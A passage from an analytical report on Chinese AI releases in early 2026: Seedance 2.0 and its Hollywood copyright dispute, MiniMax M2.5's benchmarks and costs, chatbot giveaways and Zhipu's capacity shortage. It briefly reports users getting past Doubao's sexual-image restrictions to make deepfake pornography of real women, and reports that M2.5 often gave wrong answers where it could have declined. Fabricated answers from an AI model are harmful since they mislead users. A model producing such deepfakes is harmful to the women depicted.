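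ByteDance officially released the model the next day. Baptista reported that it went viral on Chinese social media and won praise on X, including from the site's owner, Elon Musk. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it a "Sputnik" moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and said it surpassed even DeepSeek's release of R1. Ortutay (2026) quoted a leading Hollywood screenwriter's reaction, "It's likely over for us", in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*.

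These reactions were largely to clips that other people had chosen to share. A good clip shows that the model can make one, but viewers can't see how many attempts it took, whether someone edited it, or which reference images and videos the user supplied. Robinson's clip is also a poor test of character consistency, because Cruise and Pitt appear in so many films and photographs that the model may have learned their faces in training. That would make them easier to keep consistent than a new character.

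ByteDance's figures show how misleading selected videos can be. Raters gave the top mark for motion to 10.4% of Seedance's text-prompted videos and 0.6% of Kling 3.0's. The Kling figure is rough, since the percentages suggest only two top marks in 326 ratings. At these rates, 1,000 videos from each model would include about 104 excellent ones from Seedance and six from Kling. Six would be enough for an impressive thread on X, but someone who saw only those couldn't tell how much better Seedance was. Blind votes on Arena later showed that the enthusiasm for Seedance was mostly justified.

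Robinson's clip alone is useful evidence in the copyright dispute because it shows that ByteDance's safeguards failed to stop at least one user from making a video of two film stars.

### The dispute with Hollywood

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, responded almost immediately. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" and launching the service without meaningful safeguards (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*, 13 February). Disney and Paramount threatened to sue over characters such as Spider-Man and Luke Skywalker. Six studios eventually demanded that ByteDance stop training on their material and block users from generating clips based on it.

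On 20 February the MPA sent its own cease-and-desist letter, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In March the American senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, urged ByteDance to shut the model down, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026).

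ByteDance responded mainly by restricting what users could do. According to the launch post, users already had to verify their identity or obtain legal authorisation before using a real person's portrait as a reference. In the spring, ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to paying users of its video editor CapCut in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and many other countries. For these users, it blocked uploaded images of real faces or copyrighted characters and added an invisible watermark to the videos. Restrictions on uploaded images would not have stopped Robinson if the clip really came from two lines of text. It was unclear whether the safeguards covered other companies that sold access to the model, such as Higgsfield, which charged $0.30 per second of video.

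ByteDance's April paper listed, among the model's strengths in video editing, more accurate results for "well-known IP references", meaning intellectual property such as famous characters. ByteDance may have had licensed characters in mind, but the claim did not help its case and was an odd thing to advertise less than two months after the MPA's letter.

The two sides were negotiating by then. On 17 August they signed a memorandum of understanding that covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator Seedream on TikTok, CapCut and other services. Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that they released few details, so it isn't clear whether ByteDance promised anything about training data or agreed to pay for it. Rivkin now praised months of "constructive engagement". ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, said the company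 respected intellectual property and that responsible innovation was compatible with protecting it, according to DoNews' *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成合作，共同保护生成模型知识产权*. ByteDance also said newer versions of the models had stronger protections, as Business Standard reported in *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

The studios do not seem to have carried out their threat to sue over Seedance. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal did, however, sue the American image generator Midjourney, and that case was still in a California court in August, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. ByteDance had good reason to reach an agreement with the studios, since it wanted to sell Seedance abroad and to film-makers.

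It has since had some success with both. By November, customers outside China accounted for half of Seedance's revenue, according to a 36Kr report cited in TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, on 31 July, and in October let 20 studios and directors try a much higher-resolution 4K version. DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a rather promotional column, describes a seal and a mudslide that two Chinese television dramas made with AI. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests the next version is close.

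### The cloned voice and the training data

In China, Seedance 2.0 caused a different dispute. The technology blogger Pan Tianhong uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced a voice much like his. In another test, it generated a video that seemed to show parts of his company's office building that were not in the material he had provided. ChinaTalk reported that ByteDance then suspended some of the voice features.

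ChinaTalk thought the model might have had access to data it wasn't supposed to have. The simplest explanation is probably that ByteDance trained it on Pan's published videos. A model that learns from pictures and sound together could link a face in its training data to that person's voice, and a blogger's videos may well show the office too. That would not require private data, though Pan might still object. A model can also guess roughly how someone sounds from their apparent age and sex, so one good match is not conclusive.

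Many people suspect that ByteDance's main advantage is the enormous supply of videos on Douyin. ChinaTalk made this argument and attributed it to software engineers, although a reader pointed out that the person the South China Morning Post had quoted on the subject did not work for ByteDance. ChinaTalk reasoned that generating a video can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a chatbot's answer, and that Chinese companies have limited access to the best Nvidia chips. Since video models have fairly similar architectures, data seemed the most plausible way to make up for the lack of chips.

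ByteDance has not confirmed that it trained Seedance 2.0 on data from Douyin. It said only that the training data for the first version came from multiple sources. Douyin data also doesn't easily explain why Seedance beat its competitors. Kuaishou, which makes Kling 3.0, also has a huge short-video app, and Google, which makes Veo 3.1, owns YouTube, yet both models did worse in ByteDance's tests. Douyin may well have helped, but ByteDance must also have used its data well, or had a better model or more computing power than outsiders assumed.

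It makes little difference to the studios whether the videos came from Douyin, because users who upload scenes from a Spider-Man film don't give ByteDance the right to train on them. Nobody can tell from the model's outputs where it learned a character, because trailers, posters and fans' clips all show the same face and costume. Finding out would require ByteDance to disclose its training data, which a lawsuit might force it to do. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that the company had to face a suit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, an older generator. These allegations are unproven and don't show what went into Seedance 2.0.

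### Closed video models and the comparison with DeepSeek

Most of the Chinese language models in this launch season were open-weight, but the best video models were not. ByteDance, Kuaishou and MiniMax all kept theirs closed. Alibaba had released the weights of some of its Wan models, but these were not among the strongest. *TREND-10K* (2026) lists one of them, Wan 2.2, under a permissive licence.

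This weakens the Global Times's comparison with R1. Both were Chinese products that suddenly impressed and alarmed Americans, but R1 was open-weight, while nobody outside ByteDance can download Seedance 2.0. The April paper also gives competitors almost nothing to copy, whereas Zhipu built much of GLM-5 from methods that DeepSeek had published. R1 and V3 also frightened investors because they seemed cheap. ByteDance has not published what Seedance 2.0 cost to train, so investors had no similar reason to question assumptions about spending.

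Keeping the model closed also made the agreement with Hollywood possible. ByteDance could suspend the voice features and add filters because the model runs on servers it controls. If ByteDance had released the parameters in February, the MPA would have had much less to gain from an agreement.

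## MiniMax M2.5 and the other language models

MiniMax kept its video generator closed, but it let anyone download M2.5, the language model it released on the same evening as GLM-5. M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). GLM-5 has more than three times as many parameters and four times as many active ones. M2.5's small size makes it cheap to run, which was MiniMax's main selling point. The company advertised it as "intelligence too cheap to meter", adapting a 1950s phrase about nuclear electricity.

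### Why the press expected M2.2

MiniMax had released M2 in late October 2025 and M2.1 in December, so M2.2 was the obvious next number. The Decoder cited a South China Morning Post report that M2.2 would focus on parallel programming. On 29 January, *Chinese AI Spring Festival 2026* (2026), from the marketing blog Digital Applied, already counted M2.2 among "five major launches", two weeks before MiniMax's next release.

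M2.5 was probably M2.2 under a higher version number. Artificial Analysis called it an incremental upgrade. It was the same size as M2.1 and scored only two points higher on the Intelligence Index. MiniMax said M2.5 was faster partly because it was better at calling several tools at once, which roughly fits the newspaper's description of M2.2.

### How MiniMax trained it

MiniMax trained M2.5 mainly with reinforcement learning, using more than 200,000 practice environments for programming in over ten languages. It built many other environments from its own employees' work, and professionals in finance, law and the social sciences helped design office tasks.

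MiniMax's training system, Forge, puts a layer of software between the model and the agent program that uses it, so MiniMax can train the model with many different agent programs without rebuilding the rest of the system. Forge also merges training examples into a tree, presumably to avoid reprocessing text that several examples share. MiniMax says this made training about 40 times faster.

Like Zhipu, MiniMax had to handle training attempts produced by an older version of the model. Zhipu drops tokens whose probability has changed too much, while MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps them in training but limits their weight. MiniMax also rewarded good intermediate steps, because it is hard to tell from the final result of a long task which steps helped, and it considered how long each task took.

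On SWE-bench Verified, the average time per bug fell 27%, from 31.3 minutes with M2.1 to 22.8 minutes with M2.5. MiniMax calls this 37% faster, which is right if it means bugs attempted per hour.

### How good M2.5 was

M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified in MiniMax's own tests, and 51.3% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. mlabonne (2026) noted that these results were within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax ran the tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With another tool, OpenCode, M2.5 scored 76.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.9%, a difference of one bug in 500.

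M2.5 was less impressive outside coding. According to MiniMax, it scored 19.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, below M2.1's 22.2% and Opus 4.6's 30.7%. On MiniMax's test of office work, M2.5 won 59% of comparisons with other models. ARY News' *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI* gives win rates of 24.6% for M2.5's predecessor and 73.5% for Opus 4.6.

Independent test results for M2.5 are mixed. In SWE-bench's own February run, which Willison reported, M2.5 fixed 75.8% of the older bugs, three percentage points more than GLM-5. But on the newer bugs that SWE-rebench (2026) collected, M2.5 fixed 54.6%, while GLM-5 fixed 62.8%. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2 also did worse than M2.5 on the older bugs and better on the newer ones.

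M2.5's training data may have included more of the old bugs, or SWE-rebench's agent program may not have suited the model. The gap on the new bugs is nearly four times the standard error but only about five tasks, so a different selection of bugs could have changed it.

Kilo's *MiniMax 2.5 vs. GLM-5 across 3 Coding Tasks* scored GLM-5 at 90.5 out of 100 and M2.5 at 88.5, but M2.5 finished in 21 minutes while GLM-5 took 44. Three tasks are too few to rank the models, though the difference in speed is large.

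M2.5 also made up answers more often than M2.1. It answered 25% of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, and when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, that means 66 wrong answers and 9 refusals. M2.1 would have given 22 right answers and 52 wrong ones.

None of these coding scores would stand out now. By September the best model fixed 97% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

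M2.5 is open-weight, but it may not be open source in the strict sense. Artificial Analysis describes its licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, with a requirement that commercial users credit MiniMax. A database of software licences lists a separate "MiniMax Model License" from MiniMax (2026), dated 13 February, and classes it as free but proprietary.

### Was M2.5 too cheap to meter?

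MiniMax based the slogan on M2.5's running cost of $1 an hour at 100 tokens per second. An hour at that speed is 360,000 tokens, so the price is about $2.80 per million.

Only the faster version, M2.5-Lightning, ran at that speed. It cost $2.40 per million output tokens, so an hour of output cost $0.86. The remaining $0.14 would pay for about 450,000 input tokens. The same input and output would cost about $1.60 at GLM-5's prices, a difference too small to justify calling only M2.5 too cheap to meter.

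The table gives prices per million tokens from MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, Zhipu's *Pricing* page, and *Day 0 Support* by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer. Cached tokens are tokens the model has recently read, and companies charge less to process them again.

| Type of token | M2.5 | M2.5-Lightning | GLM-5 | GLM-5's price as a multiple of M2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | $0.30 | $0.30 | $1.00 | 3.3 |
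| Read from the cache | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.20 | 6.7 |
| Written | $1.20 | $2.40 | $3.20 | 2.7 |

MiniMax announced that the standard version cost half as much as Lightning, but this was true only of output tokens. In January, MiniMax was already charging the same prices for M2.1 and its fast version as it later did for M2.5 and Lightning. VentureBeat wrote that M2.5 cut the cost of frontier AI by as much as 95%, but that compares it with expensive American models, not with MiniMax's earlier prices.

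#### The cost of a finished task

An agent reads far more than it writes. M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per bug in MiniMax's tests. Even at 100 tokens per second for the full 22.8 minutes, it would have written only 137,000 tokens, about 4% of the total. It must have read the other 96%, mostly by rereading the record of its work.

The cost therefore depends heavily on the cache. Without one, reading 3.4 million tokens would cost about $1 per bug, or $2.70 an hour, before the model wrote anything. If 90% of those tokens came from the cache, reading them would cost about $0.19 per bug. Adding the most output M2.5-Lightning could have written would bring the total to about $0.52 per bug, or $1.40 an hour. MiniMax's figure of $1 an hour is reasonable for an agent with a good cache but much too low for one without.

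SWE-rebench measured the cost of each attempt on its new bugs. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the cost per bug fixed.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per fixed bug (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 1.3 million | $1.12 | $1.72 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 2.2 million | $0.76 | $1.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.9% | 3.0 million | $1.18 | $1.97 |
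| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 1.5 million | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.6% | 2.3 million | $0.13 | $0.24 |

Each fixed bug cost five times as much with GLM-5 as with M2.5, although GLM-5's ordinary token prices were only about three times as high. The two models used similar numbers of tokens, so most of the rest of the gap comes from the cache. M2.5 had the lower cache price, and 90% of its tokens came from the cache, compared with 79% for GLM-5. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives a similar ratio for running the Intelligence Index, which cost $125 with M2.5 and $547 with GLM-5.

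GLM-5 can still be the better buy despite its higher price. On 100 bugs, it would cost $63 more than M2.5 and fix about eight more, or roughly $7.70 for each additional fix, which is much less than a programmer would charge. Running M2.5 five times would instead cost $0.65 per bug. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 63.2% of the bugs, about the same success rate as a single GLM-5 attempt, which costs $0.76. Repeated attempts only help if the programmer can reliably tell which one worked.

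M2.5 was very cheap, but its usage was still worth tracking. MiniMax calculated that running four copies for a year would cost $10,000, so the cost would be substantial for a company with hundreds of agents.

### The other four models

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 combined image reading with coding, which ChinaTalk thought made it especially good at front-end development, building the part of a website or app that users see. According to Digital Applied, Moonshot also advertised an "Agent Swarm" of up to 100 agents working together. Kimi K2.5's reported score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bugs in several programming languages, was 73%, compared with 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the aggregator AI Stats. Artificial Analysis gave it 47 on the Intelligence Index, three points below GLM-5 and five above M2.5. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reported that it was two rating points behind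 GLM-5 in a coding contest judged by people, which is practically a tie. Kimi K2.5 also cost much less per fixed bug than GLM-5, so it was arguably the best value of the season.

Doubao-Seed-2.0 is a family of three general agent models of different sizes and one coding model. ByteDance kept the weights closed. Programmers could use the coding model in TRAE, ByteDance's own coding environment, or elsewhere through the API. In ByteDance's own results, the Pro version scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, slightly below Kimi K2.5. SWE-rebench does not rank it, so there is no comparable outside result for new bugs. A Chinese feminist group, 自由娜拉NORA, found that users could easily get around restrictions on sexual images in the broader Doubao service, and that people were using the service to make deepfake pornography of women they knew. ChinaTalk reported that neither ByteDance nor the internet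 regulator had responded to the group.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 also works with images and text. The main open-weight version has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Recode China AI presented it as a challenger to Google's Gemini 3. Its reported score on SWE-bench Multilingual was 69.3%, the lowest of these three. On SWE-rebench it scored higher than Kimi K2.5 and M2.5, but each attempt cost slightly more than one with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it used more than twice as many tokens. A version with 27 billion parameters scored within one point of it for less than half the cost.

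Ant Group's Ling-2.5-1T, another open-weight model, has more than a trillion parameters. Finet, a Hong Kong financial site, named Ant alongside ByteDance and Zhipu in what it said the industry was calling a "battle of the AI gods", but Ling received much less attention than the other two companies' models. It is not in SWE-rebench's ranking. Its size is weak evidence of its quality, since M2.5 beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench's old bugs with less than a quarter of the parameters.

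### Different strategies

| Model | Focus | Weights | Price | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Coding and long agent tasks | Open | Higher than M2.5, lower than the best American models | Programmers and institutions |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Coding and office work | Open | Very low | Programmers and office workers |
| Kimi K2.5 | General, with strengths in coding and images | Open | Low per task, but an expensive top subscription | Programmers and chatbot users |
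| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | General, with a separate coding model | Closed | Free chatbot, paid API | Consumers, and programmers using TRAE |
| Qwen 3.5 | General, with images | Open | Free chatbot, but expensive per task on SWE-rebench | Consumers, shoppers and programmers |
| Ling-2.5-1T | General | Open | Free to download | Programmers |

The largest companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, could give a general model to millions of consumers and use it to support their other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax had no comparable audience and concentrated on work that people would pay for. This was a bigger change for MiniMax, which was better known for its consumer apps.

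MiniMax's API prices were low, but its subscriptions were not necessarily the cheapest for heavy users of coding tools. ChinaTalk lists a top MiniMax plan at $1,500 a year and Kimi's at $1,908, while GLM-5's Max plan cost $960 in the first year. The plans have different usage limits, so these prices don't show which was the best deal.

MiniMax has since moved to much larger models. M4, released in December, is 12 times the size of M2.5. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

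### Why they all turned to agents

Almost all of these companies were now selling models that carry out tasks, whereas a year earlier the excitement had been about a chatbot. Even Alibaba's consumer app had a shopping feature that the company promoted as "agentic commerce", the Gulf Times reported.

Chinese companies seem to have followed the lead of American coding products. The Edge Singapore compared the GLM Coding Plan to Claude Code, which Anthropic does not offer in China, leaving that market open to Chinese companies. MiniMax tested M2.5 inside Claude Code and based its office test on one from OpenAI. It also gave M2.5 an interface compatible with Anthropic's, as Kankute and colleagues describe, so programmers could switch without rewriting much of their software. In July, TMTPost's *智谱、MiniMax狂飙，等待解禁的180天* still said that Chinese models needed to find their own "Claude Code moment".

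Rivalry within China better explains the pace and the low prices. MiniMax released three versions of M2 in three and a half months, and a programmer who disliked GLM-5's price could switch to M2.5 or Kimi K2.5 the same day. Coding is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can run a program's tests to check immediately whether a change works. Chinese developers might well have turned to coding agents for that reason even without an American example, though probably not so many at once.

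## Giveaways, price rises and shortages in February

During the launch season, China's largest technology companies paid consumers to use their chatbots, while Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription and still couldn't serve everyone who had bought one.

### What the companies gave away

Alibaba announced the largest budget, 3 billion yuan (about $430 million), to promote its Qwen app. From 6 February it gave users a 25-yuan voucher that, according to The Information, could buy a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee. Tencent promised 1 billion yuan in cash to users of its Yuanbao chatbot, and Baidu promised 500 million to users of Ernie.

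ByteDance was the main sponsor of the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve gala. It offered users of its Doubao chatbot 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots, drones and electric cars, as well as red envelopes containing up to 8,888 yuan.

The three announced budgets total 4.5 billion yuan. Morgan Stanley thought the companies had probably spent more than 8 billion in total, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026). The bank valued ByteDance's prizes alone at about 1.5 billion and estimated that Alibaba had spent over 5 billion rather than 3 billion.

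Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders in the first six days of its voucher giveaway, Baptista reported. If every order used a full 25-yuan voucher, Alibaba had spent its whole 3 billion yuan budget by 11 February. But it kept extending the vouchers, eventually to 3 March, and by 23 February the total had reached about 200 million orders, which would cost 5 billion yuan at 25 yuan each. The cost could be lower if some orders used no voucher or came to less than 25 yuan.

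Alibaba's orders fell from an average of about 20 million a day in the first six days to fewer than 7 million a day over the next twelve, although the vouchers were still valid. Many people had probably used theirs by then. Drinks were the most popular purchase, at 102 million cups, more than half of them milk tea.

### Whether the new users stayed

All the large chatbots gained users over the holiday, but research firms disagree about how many. The table shows QuestMobile's figures for daily users, in millions. The averages come from *Monthly App Tracker*, a report by the bank Nomura (Shi and Guo, 2026), and the peaks come from Wallstreetcn.

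| App | January average | February average | Highest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 74.5 | 95.8 | 144.5 (16 February) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5.7 | 38.0 | 73.5 (7 February) |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 7.0 | 17.2 | 40.5 (16 February) |
| Ernie (Baidu) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Another firm, AICPB, published quite different figures, which Che and Goh (2026) reported for Reuters. By its count, Doubao passed 100 million daily users on New Year's Eve, about four times its level in early February. Qwen peaked at 30 million, less than half of QuestMobile's figure, and on a different day. Yuanbao reached 50 million. The firms agree that Doubao was the largest but disagree on whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second.

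Baidu announced that monthly users of its Ernie assistant had quadrupled, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). QuestMobile found hardly any growth in the standalone Ernie app. Both may be right, because Baidu also offers the assistant inside its main search app.

Many of Qwen's new users came for one purchase. Average daily time in the app fell from 6.3 minutes before the promotion to three in the week of the New Year. Doubao's average fell less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. Shorter use isn't necessarily a bad sign for a shopping app, since customers can order tea with one sentence.

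All three larger apps lost users after the holiday. Yuanbao fell almost to its earlier level, while Doubao stayed above its own. Qwen kept the largest share of its peak, with 22 million daily users on 21 February by AICPB's count. AICPB credited this to Qwen's everyday usefulness, but the vouchers were still valid that day. Morgan Stanley made the same objection and said the real test would come when the vouchers expired.

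Daily use had dropped further by the end of March, according to *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who normally used Doubao, told NPR he had ordered a free milk tea through Qwen. "After that, I didn't use it again," he said.

In September, the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times and the average DeepSeek user 65.9 times, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Yuanbao's users opened it 38.7 times, and Qwen's and Ernie's fewer than 20 times each. Although DeepSeek had not taken part in the giveaways, its users spent an average of 136.7 minutes in the app that month, slightly more than the 132.5 minutes Doubao's users spent in theirs.

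This suggests that the vouchers did not turn most of Qwen's users into frequent ones. It doesn't show that those users all left, because an app that keeps millions of occasional shoppers will also have a low average. Telling the difference would require Qwen's daily user count for September or, better, a record of what the people who joined in February did afterwards.

Doubao kept growing, from about 163 million monthly users before the holiday, according to the Asia Society, to 419 million users in September, according to 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). The two figures may be based on different ways of counting users. It is hard to credit the gala with much of the increase, because Doubao was already the most popular chatbot in China and ByteDance had built it into Douyin.

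### Margins, habit and the regulator

Critics thought the companies were buying traffic that wouldn't last. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that the companies were all trying to get users into the habit of using their products, but that "this will hurt margins, again".

By AICPB's count, Qwen had at least 12 million more daily users on 21 February than at the start of the month. If Alibaba spent 5 billion yuan, each added user cost up to about 420 yuan ($61), or more if some left when the vouchers expired. The cost per user would be lower using QuestMobile's larger numbers. Alibaba also benefited from the orders themselves, many of which went through its own shops and travel sites.

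The companies hoped that people who had bought something through a chatbot once would do it again. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, compared the giveaways to earlier ones for payment apps, which Chen thought had helped Chinese e-commerce grow. More than 4 million of the people who ordered through Alibaba's Qwen were 60 or older, and nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas.

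The comparison with payment apps is limited. A payment app becomes more useful when friends and shops also have it, so a company that attracts enough people at once can keep them. A chatbot is about as useful even if all of a user's friends use a different one, and changing back takes a few seconds, as Li Hao found. Alibaba's best way to keep users is probably convenience. Qwen can take a user's location and payment details from Alipay, whereas users would have to provide them to a competing chatbot.

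In March, Tencent added a contact called ClawBot to WeChat so that users could give tasks to an agent called OpenClaw without opening a new app (Fortune, 2026). WeChat has more than a billion monthly users, so Tencent had less need to pay people to use the agent.

China's market regulator disliked the giveaways. ChinaTalk reported that the regulator warned against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that companies exhaust themselves without getting ahead. On 14 February it summoned seven large platforms and told them to obey the laws on pricing and unfair competition, according to Caixin. Two of the seven, the shopping site JD.com and the delivery company Meituan, were not among the main companies promoting chatbots, so the regulator was probably worried about subsidies in general.

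The warning doesn't seem to have changed much. Three days later, Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions, and Baidu's continued until 12 March. The government also had somewhat mixed aims. ChinaTalk noted that President Xi Jinping had linked AI to higher consumer spending, and 200 million subsidised orders served that purpose.

### The GLM Coding Plan, day by day

Zhipu held no giveaway and instead told customers on WeChat that it was raising the price of the GLM Coding Plan. ChinaTalk dates the announcement to the day before GLM-5's release, and Reuters to Thursday 12 February. The rise was at least 30% and took effect immediately, but existing subscribers kept their old prices, according to Li and Cash. Zhipu attributed the rise to a rapid increase in users.

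Some reports gave much larger increases. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* reported that subscription prices rose by 30% to 60% and API prices by 67% to 100%. The subscription range is compatible with Zhipu's announced figure, which was a minimum.

The 67% rise in the API price appears to be relative to GLM-5's predecessor. Zhipu charged $1.00 per million input tokens for GLM-5, so the earlier price would have been about $0.60. GLM-5 is bigger and costs more to run, but it uses only 25% more active parameters per token than GLM-4.5, so the computing per token probably rose by less than the price. Zhipu also had to hold about twice as many parameters in memory, which takes more chips, so it's hard to say how much of the increase was extra profit.

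Traffic surged within hours of the release, and Zhipu looked for more computing power. It expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times and limited sales of the Coding Plan. Users still faced queues, slow answers and stuttering.

On 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, Zhipu publicly invited chipmakers to help make GLM-5 run faster and companies with large pools of chips to help serve it. Most of the country was on holiday, which probably made it harder to sign contracts or install servers.

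Zhipu apologised to users in a letter on 21 February, though Zhong of the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that it came out on Sunday the 22nd. The company said it felt "deeply ashamed" and admitted that it had not explained its rules clearly enough, had given people access to GLM-5 too slowly, and had designed the upgrade for existing users badly.

By then, subscribers to the most expensive plan, Max, had full access to GLM-5. Those on the middle plan, Pro, could face limits at busy times. Those on the cheapest plan, Lite, would have to wait until after the New Year and would at first get the model only in off-peak hours. Zhipu offered refunds to Lite and Pro subscribers who cancelled before 6 March.

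Existing subscribers had avoided the price rise, but many couldn't use GLM-5. Zhipu's apology was mostly about how it had treated these subscribers. A chip shortage explains why some people had to wait, but not why the rules were unclear.

### Why too many users can be a problem

Each customer of an AI model takes up time on a limited number of chips, because the model does new computing for every token it reads or writes. Ordinary software companies, by contrast, can usually add a customer at almost no cost.

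Agents strain computing capacity much more than chatbots do. A short exchange with a chatbot might use 1,000 tokens. GLM-5 used an average of 2.2 million tokens per attempt to fix a bug on SWE-rebench, equal to 2,200 such exchanges. If 10,000 programmers each gave it 20 such jobs in a day, they would use 440 billion tokens, 11 times what Pony Alpha processed on its first day, by Hugging Face's count. Most of the tokens would come from the cache and take little new computing, but Zhipu would still have to store them.

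The storage also limits how many people can use a server at once. GLM-5 keeps 576 numbers for each token in each of its 78 layers. A session that fills the 200,000-token context window therefore needs:

576 × 78 × 200,000 ≈ 9 billion numbers

At two bytes each, the numbers take up about 18 gigabytes, so a server with 500 gigabytes left after loading the model could hold about 27 sessions of that length. It could hold more if sessions were shorter or Zhipu stored the numbers in a more compact form, but the limit would still be low compared with the number of people who might want to use the model at once.

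Queues also grow faster than traffic. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is:

T = S ÷ (1 − u)

where S is the time the work itself takes and u is the share of the server's capacity in use. At 80% of capacity, an answer takes five times as long as the work. At 95%, it takes 20 times as long. An increase in traffic of less than a fifth can therefore make users wait four times as long. Real systems work on many requests at once, so the exact numbers would differ, but this is roughly how a service can go from comfortable to unusable within hours.

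A subscription adds a financial problem, because heavy users pay the same fee as light ones. GLM-5's Max plan cost $960 for the first year, or $80 a month. At API prices, each SWE-rebench attempt cost $0.76, so $80 would pay for 105 attempts, about five per working day. If the plan's limits allowed it, someone who ran 20 a day would use more than $300 worth of tokens a month. CnTechPost was right to warn that a larger scale could bring larger losses, although API prices are not the same as Zhipu's costs.

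ByteDance had no such trouble on the busiest night of the season. During the gala, a host invited viewers to take part through Doubao, and ByteDance's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute, according to Caixin (2026). Pony Alpha had processed about 40 billion in its first day. ByteDance runs a large cloud business and knew when demand would peak, while Zhipu had far fewer chips and had to guess how much demand there would be for GLM-5.

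### Strong demand or scarce supply

The shortage probably reflected both rising demand and limited supply. Zhipu raised prices and, by its own account, added chips, but it still did not have enough capacity. If that account is accurate, demand must have grown.

The size of the demand is much harder to judge. Zhipu limited the number of subscriptions on sale, so outsiders can't learn much from a sell-out without knowing the limit. They can't learn much from the queues either, because queues also depend on how many chips Zhipu had to begin with.

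CnTechPost took the price rise as evidence that demand for premium models was inelastic, meaning that people would buy nearly as much at a higher price. This seems premature. Existing subscribers were still paying the old price and could have caused much of the overload. New subscribers had only a few days to react to the higher price, in a week when many people wanted to try the new model whatever it cost. Renewals some months later would be better evidence.

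Analysts at Guolian Minsheng Securities were more optimistic about the shortage's effect on Zhipu. According to GMT8 Press, they argued that model companies could profit from scarce computing power by charging different prices for different levels of service. They also noted that foreign cloud providers, including Google, had raised prices in the same month. Those increases suggest that computing power was scarce everywhere and that GLM-5's quality was not the only reason Zhipu could raise prices.

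Competition limited how far Zhipu could take this strategy. A programmer who didn't want to queue could use MiniMax's M2.5 for about a third of the price. Because GLM-5 is open-weight, other companies could also run it on their own chips and sell access. That would ease the shortage for users, but the money would go to those companies rather than to Zhipu.

Demand seems to have lasted beyond the launch. Zhipu's API revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 28 times that of a year earlier. The supply problem seems to have lasted too. Zhipu (2026) also reported that it made the Coding Plan available to all users in August, which suggests that it had restricted sales for much of the time since the launch.

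The shortage is weak evidence that Zhipu hurried to release GLM-5 before DeepSeek released V4, since a company that was free to wait might have secured more chips first. But a company whose usage is growing quickly may well run short in any month, and Zhipu could easily have underestimated the surge because it had never experienced one like it.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

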